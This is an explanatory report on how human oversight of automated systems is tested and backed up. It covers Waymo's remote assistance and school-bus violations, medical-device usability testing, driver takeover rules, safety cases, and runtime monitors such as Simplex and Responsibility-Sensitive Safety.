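The violations continued after the update. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists three in December and the one on January 12, which brought the school district's count to 24. In early December the district had lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district had also asked Waymo to suspend service while students were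 traveling to and from school, but Waymo refused.

The two sides disagree about how Waymo compares with human drivers. The district's police pointed out that about 98% of drivers cited once weren't cited again, while Waymo received two dozen citations. That comparison is unfair to Waymo because its fleet meets far more buses than any one driver does. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, while Waymo says it is better. Comparing violations per encounter would resolve the disagreement, but neither side has published a full calculation.

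On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had improved significantly and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and citations depend on someone recording the violation. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, but Koopman notes that the reports from Atlanta relied on people who happened to see the cars.

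Investigators working on the query have to find the causes of the later incidents, which may not all be in the software. On January 12 the car stayed still until the agent answered, so the recalled fault doesn't seem to explain that incident. If wrong answers from agents caused other violations too, Waymo would need to change how its agents work or what evidence a car needs before it moves.

### Forty-three cars per agent

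Waymo disclosed in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. If each request takes 30 seconds, handling one from each of those vehicles takes 43 × 30 = 1,290 seconds, or about 21 minutes. An agent would therefore have no free time if every vehicle sent a request once every 21 minutes.

Waymo hasn't published how long requests actually take or how often they occur. Some vehicles are always charging or parked, which leaves more agent time for the others, but some of the 70 agents belong to the team that handles collisions and other emergencies. In normal conditions, sharing the agents across the fleet works well. If requests arrive at random and keep the agents busy 80% of the time, standard queueing theory predicts that about one request in 20 will wait, and that those waits will average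 about two seconds.

The arrangement is much weaker when the requests aren't independent. A pool of 70 can handle a busy hour in Phoenix because Los Angeles is probably quieter, but a citywide emergency gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars sometimes request confirmation before crossing at a dark traffic signal. The San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025 caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog left some cars waiting.

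Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts the San Francisco fleet at about 1,000 cars. If they all asked for help at once and 70 remote agents spent 30 seconds on each, the last car would wait about seven minutes, even if the agents handled no other city. If each car reached another dark traffic signal two minutes after getting an answer and asked again, the queue would never clear, and each car would stand still for about five of every seven minutes.

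A shortage of agents probably isn't the whole explanation, however. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every crossing had needed a 30-second answer, 70 agents could have given them all in 50 minutes. So the requests must have come in bursts, taken much longer than 30 seconds, or failed to get through. At least some cars probably couldn't reach an agent because the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, and more agents wouldn't have helped those cars.

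CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports 63 cases of cars stopped in intersections, though most cars pulled over and parked. The number of cars stalled by slow confirmations is unknown because a Waymo lawyer told regulators it was a "trade secret," according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026).

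The city couldn't easily reach Waymo's staff either. San Francisco's emergency management chief, Mary Ellen Carroll, testified that one of her employees spent nearly an hour on hold. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* also reports her complaint that police and firefighters had to move the cars themselves. Waymo apologized for the communication failures. It said first responders had asked for the ability to move its cars, and that it didn't want this to become the default.

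Remote assistance also deals with one car at a time. Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have to free them in a particular order. An agent answering one car's question may not know that another Waymo is blocking it.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark traffic signals more decisively. In effect, it made the service safer by having the cars request human confirmation less often. It had introduced these checks as a precaution early on, when it had fewer cars. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that less human involvement would be safer, and that the cars could have pulled over without a connection.

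Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules that require backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Koopman called the stoppage an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025) and said that regulators should require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. These proposals are compatible. A car should be able to clear an intersection without help, and the company should still have enough staff and a working connection to help the cars that can't.

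Waymo cars were part of a traffic jam during San Francisco's July 4 celebrations in 2026. The mayor then called for statewide standards for automated vehicles during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic chaos* (2026).

### Surgeons and clinics at a distance

Remote surgeons, like remote drivers, control each movement and have to cope with a delay. In September 2001, Jacques Marescaux sat at a console in New York and removed the gallbladder of a woman in Strasbourg, France. He and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the average delay was 155 milliseconds. An instrument moving at 5 centimeters per second travels almost 8 millimeters in that time, which is enough to damage a blood vessel.

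The surgeons had a dedicated high-speed connection, and a team stood beside the patient in case it failed. A driverless taxi relies on public mobile networks and has no such team aboard. The operation showed that surgery across an ocean was possible, but we can't estimate from one success how often such operations would go wrong.

Remote monitoring of implanted heart devices is more like remote assistance. The device sends data to a clinic, where staff decide whether the patient needs attention. Researchers have tested this in large randomized trials. In a trial of 1,339 people with implanted defibrillators, published in *Circulation* in 2010, Varma and colleagues found that remote monitoring cut the median time before a physician evaluated a heart-rhythm problem from 36 days to less than two.

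Faster detection doesn't always improve health. Morgan and colleagues followed 1,650 people with heart failure and implanted devices, and reported in 2017 that weekly remote monitoring didn't reduce deaths or unplanned cardiovascular hospital stays. A clinic can usually take hours or days over these decisions because the defibrillator makes the most urgent one itself. When it detects a dangerous rhythm, it delivers a shock within seconds, even without a connection to the clinic.

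## How is human oversight tested before and after approval?

Most tests of human oversight check whether a person can notice an alarm, find the right button or take the wheel. Few also check whether having that person there prevents injuries. In remote heart monitoring, for example, one trial found that clinics responded much sooner, while another found no fall in deaths.

### What would count as success

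Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberately assigned work and count it as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, training staff and installing a stop button are not enough to show that a hospital's oversight works.

Human oversight can be divided into at least three layers. Real-time overseers deal with individual outputs, systemic overseers look for patterns and change the system or its use, and compliance overseers enforce rules and contracts. With automated insulin delivery, the wearer is the real-time overseer. She compares the pump's readings with how she feels, and can override a dose or switch the automation off. Clinicians and the manufacturer's engineers look for longer-term patterns, such as high glucose after most meals.

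Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three increasingly demanding grades of effectiveness. They don't assign a measure to each, but these would fit:

| Grade | What the person has to do | What a test could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Handover | Take over when the system fails or reaches its limits | The share of takeovers that end safely, not just with a hand on the wheel |
| Error detection | Recognize a bad output and stop it | The share of errors caught (d) and the share of harmless actions made harmful (f) |
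| Synergy | Stop the errors and leave good outputs alone | The harm rate of person and machine together, compared with each alone |

An overseer can detect errors well without achieving synergy. Suppose planning software for a surgical robot makes a harmful choice in 2% of cases, and a surgeon planning alone does so in 3%. If she catches 60% of the software's errors but makes 0.5% of its good plans harmful, the joint rate is 0.8% + 0.49% ≈ 1.3%, which is better than either alone. If she makes 1.5% of the good plans harmful, the joint rate is about 2.3%, which is worse than the software alone even though she still catches most of its errors.

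Synergy, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone, seems to be uncommon. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Synergy is also expensive to test for, and manufacturers usually test something easier. A trial would need about 5,000 operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 2% and 1.3%.

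### Simulated use of medical devices

Before selling a device, manufacturers test whether people can use it safely, following the international standard IEC 62366-1. In the United States they also follow FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), which the agency first issued in 2016. The August 2026 revision updated the terminology but not the core expectations for testing, according to a summary by the consultancy Emergo by UL, *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

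The main test simulates the critical tasks, which are those that could seriously harm someone if the user does them wrongly or not at all. For an insulin pump, one such task would be responding to a blockage alarm. In its 2016 guidance, FDA recommends recruiting people like the real users and giving them the final design, the usual training and realistic conditions, such as dim light or several alarms at once. It advises against asking participants to think aloud, because people don't normally use a device that way. It also recommends waiting at least an hour or so between training and testing, because people forget what they have learned.

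The testers record errors and close calls, then interview the participants about what happened. If a participant makes a serious error, the manufacturer has to show that its fix works, not just promise a clearer manual.

FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If all 15 stop an unsafe dose, the true failure rate p could still be substantial. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁵, and setting this to 5% gives

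p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18.

Even if no participant fails, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. The manufacturer would need 59 participants without a failure to lower that limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

FDA intends the test to reveal design flaws, such as a stop button that is hard to find, not to measure a failure rate. A small group can be enough to find such flaws. The agency cites a 2003 study of office software in which samples of 15 people found 97% of the known problems on average, and never less than 90%. But a problem that affects 5% of users has about a 54% chance of appearing among 15 people, and one that affects 1% has a 14% chance. The test also can't show how often a tired nurse will fail to press the stop button.

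The rules on modified devices leave a larger gap in testing. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026), a presentation by two FDA specialists, gives the example of software that detects lesions in the gut. If the manufacturer changes the detection algorithm but not the interface, intended use or user training, it needs to submit only a conclusion and a short summary, with no new data from user testing.

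A new algorithm makes different errors, and physicians may trust it more, so whether they can operate the software is not the only question. Suppose the old version missed 10% of lesions and physicians found 60% of those themselves, so 4% of all lesions went unnoticed. If the new version misses 5%, but physicians have come to rely on it and find only 20% of those, 4% still go unnoticed. Patients would not benefit from the improved algorithm, and a test of the algorithm alone would not reveal this.

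*FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that manufacturers of some other modified devices can submit a reasoned argument instead of new user tests. The argument must include objective evidence that the existing protections still work. The FDA's new examples of modified devices include a controller for automated insulin delivery.

### Takeover and attention tests for cars

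UN Regulation No. 157, the motorway regulation with the model driver, also sets takeover requirements. The car must consider the driver unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, a head movement or use of the controls, in the last 30 seconds. When it asks the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself.

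Ten seconds is much better than the seven that most experimenters use. If the maneuver takes four seconds, the driver has six left to take over instead of three. By the same rough calculation, about 5% of drivers talking on the phone in dense traffic would need more than six seconds, while two-thirds would need more than three.

The regulation also limits the harm when a takeover fails. For an event the car can anticipate, such as a motorway exit, it must request a takeover early enough to stop beforehand if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 meters in ten seconds and another 163 while braking at 4 m/s², so it must make the request more than half a kilometer ahead. This protects a sleeping driver better than any test of her reactions could, although a car stopped in a motorway lane endangers others. The regulation's tests cover the car's part of the handover but set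 no pass mark for how well ordinary drivers take over.

A driver-assistance system may fail without warning, so its driver must be able to notice errors as well as take over. Ratings of these systems focus on whether the car detects an inattentive driver. In 2024 IIHS rated 14 systems on safeguards such as driver monitoring and attention reminders. It rated eleven poor, two marginal, one acceptable and none good. Since 2023 Euro NCAP, the European safety rating program, has also given cars credit for detecting distracted or drowsy drivers.

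Such ratings give carmakers a reason to improve driver monitoring, but a driver can watch the road and still not intervene. Victor and colleagues showed this in 2018 on a Swedish test track, where 76 people supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for about 30 minutes and then failed to avoid an object in its lane. Twenty-one of them (28%) hit the object even though they were looking at it, so a camera checking whether they were watching the road would not have flagged them. Many had expected the car to avoid the object.

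That experiment comes much closer to a real test of error detection than the ratings do, because the failure followed a long period of reliable driving. It's also hard to repeat. A driver who has had one such surprise will expect another, so each participant provides only one useful result.

### The supervisor in a safety case

A safety case breaks the claim that a system is acceptably safe into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) write in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* that Britain's offshore oil industry adopted the method after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. If a safety case relies on a supervisor to stop dangerous actions, the claim that the supervisor will catch them needs evidence, just as a claim about the brakes would.

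Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, built part of such an argument for the AI Clinician, the program that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Using the literature and expert opinion, they defined four hazardous decisions. They then looked for these in hospital records covering 984,269 decision points:

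| Hazardous decision | Times it could have arisen | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| The maximum vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 54% |
| The maximum fluid dose, despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

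The original program had learned from a reward for patients who survived 90 days. The researchers added a penalty for each hazardous decision and retrained it. Clinicians had made one of the four hazardous decisions at 2.2% of all decision points. The original program would have done so at 2.0%, and the retrained one at 1.9%, or 12% less often than the clinicians. The penalty made the program somewhat safer by this measure, but the retrained program still recommended a hazardous decision nearly 19,000 times.

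The study tested the program on past records, with no clinicians supervising it. Festor and colleagues left it to later work to examine how clinicians would respond, and that work included the intensive-care simulation in which physicians stopped 83% of unsafe doses. The two results come from different tests, so they may not combine reliably. If they do, with the program making a hazardous recommendation 1.9% of the time and physicians missing 17% of those, only about 0.3% of all recommendations would be hazardous and get past physicians.

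That calculation assumes that physicians are about as good at catching these hazards as they were at catching the extreme doses in the simulation, and the table gives a strong reason to doubt it. Clinicians left low blood pressure untreated in 54% of cases. If they reject only decisions they wouldn't have made, they would catch at most 46% of the program's errors of this kind. Supervisors add much less safety when they tend to make the same mistakes as the program, which is a risk here because the program learned from records of clinicians' decisions.

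Festor and colleagues suggest another explanation, that clinicians may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. If so, many of the "hazardous" decisions were reasonable, and clinicians would be a better check than the table implies. But the program's 12% improvement would also mean less, because some of the decisions it avoided wouldn't have been dangerous. The study didn't examine patients' outcomes, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

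A safety case can also be badly wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found the aircraft's safety case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption among those who prepared it that the Nimrod was safe anyway. A safety case that relies on a human supervisor could easily go wrong the same way, since most people naturally assume that a trained professional will notice a serious mistake.

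### A case for ethical acceptability

Porter and colleagues extend the safety case to ethics. Their top-level claim is that using a system for its intended purpose, in its intended setting, is ethically acceptable. By this they mean that nobody the system affects could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it.

An imagined robotaxi service illustrates the argument. The company first lists who benefits, including passengers, residents and its own shareholders, with evidence for each benefit. It then lists who bears the remaining risks, including injuries, lost privacy and lost jobs. Third, it lists limits on people's control over their own lives. The company must also be open about the system and its own decisions.

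The main question is whether the three lists are fair together. No group should bear only risk, and people who bear risk for very little benefit should receive compensation. The service shouldn't entrench existing inequalities, for instance by being unusable for disabled passengers. Finally, specialists and representatives of the affected groups discuss any remaining issues and adjust the plan until everyone can accept it.

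Porter and colleagues' approach could lead to different decisions from a comparison of crash rates. However good its average record was, a company following this approach would have to reduce the danger to night repair crews from taxis that drive into closures, or give the crews some benefit in return, before using freeways.

Human control is one part of the argument. The people involved need enough time, knowledge and skill to intervene, and controls they can reach. Where manual override isn't possible, the system should stop safely by itself. Porter and colleagues suggest that it may be better for a robotaxi to stop before handing over control, so that a passenger or remote operator doesn't take the blame for a crash they could hardly have prevented.

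They leave many questions open, including how much lost privacy or psychological harm is tolerable and how to measure it. They also recognize that the richest participants could dominate the final discussion. A company could still write a persuasive case for a service that many residents dislike, but it would have to state who bears the risk and why that is fair, which residents could then challenge.

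### Planted errors and silent trials

Testers can measure how well people detect errors during ordinary work by planting errors. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The screener doesn't know which images were inserted until she responds, so the airport can calculate how many she catches.

Planted errors are most useful when they are rare. Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

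The method would suit remote assistance for robotaxis. A company could send its agents recorded scenes, such as a school bus with its stop arms out, mixed in with real requests. No car on the road would depend on the answers to these scenes, so a mistake would hurt nobody. If 70 agents each received one such scene an hour, the company would have 300 answers in a little over four hours. If none was wrong, it could conclude with 95% confidence that agents get fewer than 1% of such scenes wrong. At 30 seconds a scene, the test would take less than 1% of the agents' time.

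Planting errors in a machine that acts directly on someone is much riskier. A hospital that planted an overdose in a working infusion pump would need another safeguard to block it if the nurse didn't, and that safeguard could fail too. It is safer to test pumps and cars in a simulator or on a test track.

In a silent trial, a system runs alongside normal practice but nobody sees or acts on its output. Researchers can then compare its decisions with what people did. In 2022 Kwong and colleagues described such a trial of a program that reads infants' kidney scans at a Toronto children's hospital. Before any clinician had relied on the program, the researchers discovered that it initially did much worse on new patients than on the stored scans used to develop it.

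Silent trials work less well for a control loop. If a silent insulin algorithm would have given a larger dose than the wearer received, her next glucose reading still reflects the smaller dose, so the algorithm's later decisions respond to a situation it would have changed. A silent trial also shows only the machine's errors, not whether an overseer would catch them. But researchers could save those errors and plant them in a simulation, which would test clinicians on mistakes the system really makes rather than invented ones.

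### After release

Once a system is in use, its logs record how often people override it. A fall in overrides could mean either that the machine has improved or that people have stopped checking it. The logs also leave out errors that nobody noticed, as do recordings of drivers' takeovers.

An independent audit can fill this gap. Suppose reviewers examine 2,000 outputs without knowing what the overseer decided, and find 20 dangerous ones, 12 of which the overseer had stopped. The estimate of d is then 60%. With 20 dangerous outputs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%, so the audit would have to be much larger, or continue for years, to detect a moderate decline in d.

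The data can also be incomplete. Gaube and colleagues note that stored insulin records may have gaps where devices failed to synchronize, and may not show that the wearer had been ill or exercising. A clinician may then blame the algorithm's settings for a series of low glucose readings that exercise caused.

### Long shifts, staffing and ignored reports

Testers rarely observe overseers for a full shift, let alone a year of shifts. A participant who has just had a lunch break after training is in a very different state from a remote agent who is more than ten hours into a 12-hour shift. The FDA wants tests to include rare situations that could cause serious harm, but acknowledges that manufacturers may find these hard to identify.

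Overseers' skills can also change after approval. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced physicians at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the physicians found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterward. This wasn't a randomized trial, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop. If the physicians did lose skill, a test before approval would have overestimated how well they could check the AI later.

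Staffing is hard to test because most studies examine one overseer at a time. Air traffic control tests it better. Gaube and colleagues describe supervisors who watch the workload in each section of airspace and merge or split sections when necessary, and most organizations run a changed system in simulation for several weeks without an incident before using it. A robotaxi company could run a similar test by giving a normal shift of agents the requests made during the San Francisco power cut, with some connections down.

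An alert overseer achieves little if nobody acts on what she reports. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system and found that two people shared responsibility for oversight and each might leave a problem to the other. They also warn that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting outputs quickly.

Inspectors could test an organization's response by submitting a realistic report and seeing who receives it, how long they take to respond and whether anything changes. Real incidents provide the same information. Waymo finished updating its fleet 56 days after the first school bus violation in its recall. Violations continued, so an inspector would also have to check whether the correction worked.

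## Can safety and ethical rules be built into the machine instead?

Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds. Engineers can build one using a runtime monitor, a simple, checkable component that watches a complex controller and overrides it when the system nears a safety limit. A monitor doesn't lose attention as a person does, and it can act within milliseconds. But it catches only the dangers that engineers have defined and that the machine's sensors detect. Researchers have started to write ethical rules in a similar form, and these rules have the same weakness.

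### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for a runtime monitor is the Simplex architecture. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with two sorting programs, a slow one that a programmer has proved correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. The programmer can still use the fast one safely, because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it. If the fast program finishes late or gets the order wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead.

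Often nobody can say whether a particular steering command is correct, so Sha proposes checking whether the machine could still be kept safe after carrying it out. Alongside the complex controller, engineers build a simple one that they can verify. They work out the set S of states from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe. In each cycle, the complex controller proposes a command and a monitor predicts the resulting state x′. If x′ is in S, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

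A machine that starts in S will stay there, because every command that passes the check leads to another state in S. This is true however badly the complex controller behaves, so nobody has to verify a neural network. The argument holds only if the monitor's predictions are right and the switch happens in time.

The Boeing 777 uses a version of this design. Its normal flight software is sophisticated, and its backup uses control laws from the older 747, which engineers understand very well. Sha explains that the normal software should keep the aircraft within conditions the backup can handle. The backup can be simple enough to verify because it doesn't have to fly as efficiently as the normal software. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex.

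Sha applies the same reasoning to people. After major surgery, a patient may be able to get more morphine from a pump by pressing a button, but too much could kill her. Engineers can't verify the patient any more than they can verify a neural network, so the pump has to be safe whatever she does. Such pumps usually limit the patient's control by ignoring the button for several minutes after each dose.

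Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a version for neural networks. They put the monitor and the simple controller in an isolated part of the same computer chip, so that a software crash or a cyberattack on the network's side can't disable them. They tested it on a pendulum balancing upright and on a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner, and in both tests the fallback prevented failures caused by the network. For the pendulum, they could calculate a region from which the simple controller was sure to recover. They couldn't write equations for everything a rover might meet, so they set limits such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles. These limits offer a weaker guarantee, and city driving is much more like the rover's task than the pendulum's.

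Nesti and colleagues also warn that a machine can become unstable if control keeps switching between its two controllers. One remedy is to wait until the machine is well inside the safe region before returning control to the neural network.

Some backup controllers are themselves too complex to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that verification with checks during operation. The backup controller repeatedly generates a complete escape plan, and a monitor checks each plan before letting the machine continue. If the latest plan fails the check, the machine carries out the last one that passed. In simulations, this kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the neural networks flying them sometimes issued unsafe commands.

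### Stopping insulin in time

Many insulin pumps stop delivery when the wearer's glucose is low or predicted to be low soon. This works much like Simplex. The usual dosing program is the complex controller, giving no insulin is the simple one, and a glucose reading or forecast triggers the switch. Tandem's Basal-IQ software, for example, fits a straight line to the last four readings and suspends insulin if the line drops below 80 mg/dL within 30 minutes. Readings of 110, 106, 102 and 98 fall by 4 every five minutes, so the forecast for 30 minutes ahead is 98 − 6 × 4 = 74, and the pump suspends insulin. Delivery resumes when glucose begins to rise.

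Suspending insulin clearly helps. In 2013 Bergenstal and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 247 people who used a pump and sensor for three months, about half of them with a feature that stopped insulin for up to two hours at a preset low reading. The group with the feature had about 38% less exposure to low glucose at night, measured by both how low it went and for how long, and their average glucose control was no worse. There were only four severe episodes, all in the group without the feature, which is too few to compare the groups reliably. Basal-IQ's forecast also helped in a 2018 trial by Forlenza and colleagues, in which 103 people spent 2.6% of their time below 70 mg/dL with it and 3.2% without.

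But the pump can't take back insulin it has already delivered. Suppose the wearer at 98 mg/dL still has one unit of earlier insulin to absorb, and each unit lowers her glucose by 40. Ignoring food and the sugar her liver releases, her glucose will fall to 58 even though the pump has stopped. To keep it from falling below 70 without food, the pump would have had to stop at 110. In Simplex terms, she had already left S when the forecast triggered the switch, so her safety depends on an alarm and something to eat. Researchers have tested pumps that can also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, which would give the simple controller a way to correct the error.

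Suspension can also start unnecessarily, because a sleeper who lies on her sensor can squeeze the tissue around it and cause a falsely low reading. The two-hour limit in the 2013 trial is a sensible precaution because it restricts the harm a false reading can do.

### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed the best-known set of formal safety rules for cars, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, at the driving-technology company Mobileye (*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, 2017). They wanted to turn the legal duty of reasonable care into mathematics. Under these rules, a car should not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It should take care where it can't see far, and avoid any crash it can without causing another.

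The rule against hitting the car in front requires a minimum gap D:

D = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − w² ÷ 2c

- v is the speed of the following car, and w is the speed of the car ahead.
- ρ is the following car's response time.
- a is the most that the following car might accelerate during that time.
- b is the least braking that it will then apply.
- c is the hardest braking that it assumes from the car ahead.

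The first two terms are the distance the following car covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the distance the car ahead travels while stopping. If D is negative, any gap is enough.

Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², braking of 4 m/s² for the following car and 8 m/s² for the car ahead. Then

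D = 10 + 0.25 + 441 ÷ 8 − 400 ÷ 16 = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 meters.

That is very close to the two-second gap that many drivers learn to keep.

When the gap falls below D, the car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. The proof shows step by step that if the gap is safe at one moment, either it stays safe or the car brakes in time to reach another safe moment or a stop. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof of the rule. Because the proof covers a mathematical model of the cars, the researchers also ran the rule in simulation and looked for cases where the simulated cars behaved differently from the model.

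The choice of c involves a trade-off between safety and road capacity. If the car ahead hits a stationary truck, it decelerates much faster than 8 m/s², and the proof no longer applies. A car could guard against this by treating every car ahead as stationary, which removes the last term and raises D to about 65 meters. But a lane would then carry about 1,000 cars an hour instead of 1,600, assuming every car is 5 meters long and keeps the minimum gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because they determine what every driver may assume about others.

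### Bad readings and no way out

The following-distance rule depends on the measured gap. If the real gap is 35 meters but the sensors report 45, the monitor detects no violation. If the car ahead then brakes as hard as the formula allows for, the following car could hit it at about 24 km/h despite obeying the rule throughout. If the software doesn't detect a pedestrian at all, there is no gap to calculate. Uber's car in Tempe had this kind of problem, since it couldn't predict Elaine Herzberg's path while its classification of her kept changing.

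Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose having at least two independent systems detect each object. If each system misses one object in 10,000, and they fail independently, both will miss only one object in 100 million. But if just 1% of one system's misses have a cause that also makes the other miss, such as heavy rain, both will miss about one object in a million, a hundred times as many. Developers can reduce these shared failures by using different kinds of sensor, but they still have to show how often the sensors fail together.

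Sometimes no action is safe. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway can't guarantee that none of the cars around it will swerve into it, and it could avoid that risk only by staying off the road. The rules therefore aim to ensure that the car never causes a crash, though other cars may still hit it.

Suppose, for example, that another car cuts in 20 meters ahead of an automated car at the same speed and brakes at 8 m/s². If the automated car brakes at only the minimum 4 m/s², it will hit the other car at about 46 km/h, and under the rules the other driver is responsible. If it brakes at 8 m/s² instead, it will stop about 7 meters short of the other car. The rule about avoidable crashes requires it to do so, unless braking that hard would make the car behind run into it. In that case, the monitor must compare the danger to people in front with the danger to people behind, which is partly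 an ethical question.

Simplex has the same difficulty when the simple controller has no safe state to put the machine in. A surgical robot can stop moving and leave a patient bleeding. In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars reached a kind of minimal risk condition when they stopped at dark traffic signals, and some blocked emergency vehicles. Their engineers' definition of safety covered the car and its surroundings, but the harm occurred several streets away.

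### Writing ethical rules with exceptions

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety already contains social judgments. In effect, it forbids aggressive driving and permits assertive driving, and the line between them depends on what a society accepts. Other researchers have tried to write down such judgments directly as social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules. Each rule has a default and a series of exceptions, because most ethical rules have exceptions.

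De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine such rules for a humanoid robot that helps people with diabetes through diet and exercise at a rehabilitation center. One of them covers mealtimes:

- If the patient isn't ready to eat, the robot reminds her.
- Unless she is asleep, in which case it wakes her gently, and alerts a nurse if this takes more than five minutes.
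- Unless she is in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, in which case it lets her sleep and informs a nurse.
- Unless she is at risk of dangerously low glucose, in which case it alerts a nurse.

A separate program, the enforcer, applies the rules while the robot works. It turns sensor data into true-or-false conditions, such as "the patient is asleep", and runs them through a formal model of the rules. It then sends the resulting duty to the robot, which carries it out before its other planned tasks. Simplex switches to a backup controller that keeps the machine within physical limits, whereas the enforcer gives the robot's ordinary planner the duty it must carry out next.

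The researchers tested the system with 750 random combinations of conditions, and it selected the expected duty every time. The whole process took 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. That is fast enough for a robot serving lunch, but a car at 20 m/s would travel about 1.5 meters in the average time. Rule evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it stayed short for rule sets as large as those published so far. The researchers also showed a real humanoid robot following one of the rules, but without the rule's time limits.

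The 750 successes show only that the program follows its rules. The mealtime rule has a flaw that these tests could not have revealed. In the published logic, an exception counts only if all the exceptions before it also apply. If a patient at risk of low glucose is in REM sleep, the robot alerts a nurse immediately. In any other stage of sleep, the REM exception doesn't apply, so the program never reaches the glucose exception, and the robot spends up to five minutes waking her gently before it calls anyone. Surely nobody intended this, but the researchers worked out the expected answers from the same logic, so the program passed. The robot's main program might deal with such an emergency separately, as De Sanctis and colleagues recommend for severe physical problems during exercise.

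In the tests, the enforcer also received conditions directly instead of relying on the robot to perceive them. One condition in the rules is that a patient is "particularly distressed". In a real center, the robot would have to judge this itself, and it would sometimes be wrong. Ethical rules depend on perception as much as rules about following distance do, but distress is much harder to measure than the distance between vehicles.

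### The Moral Machine and its critics

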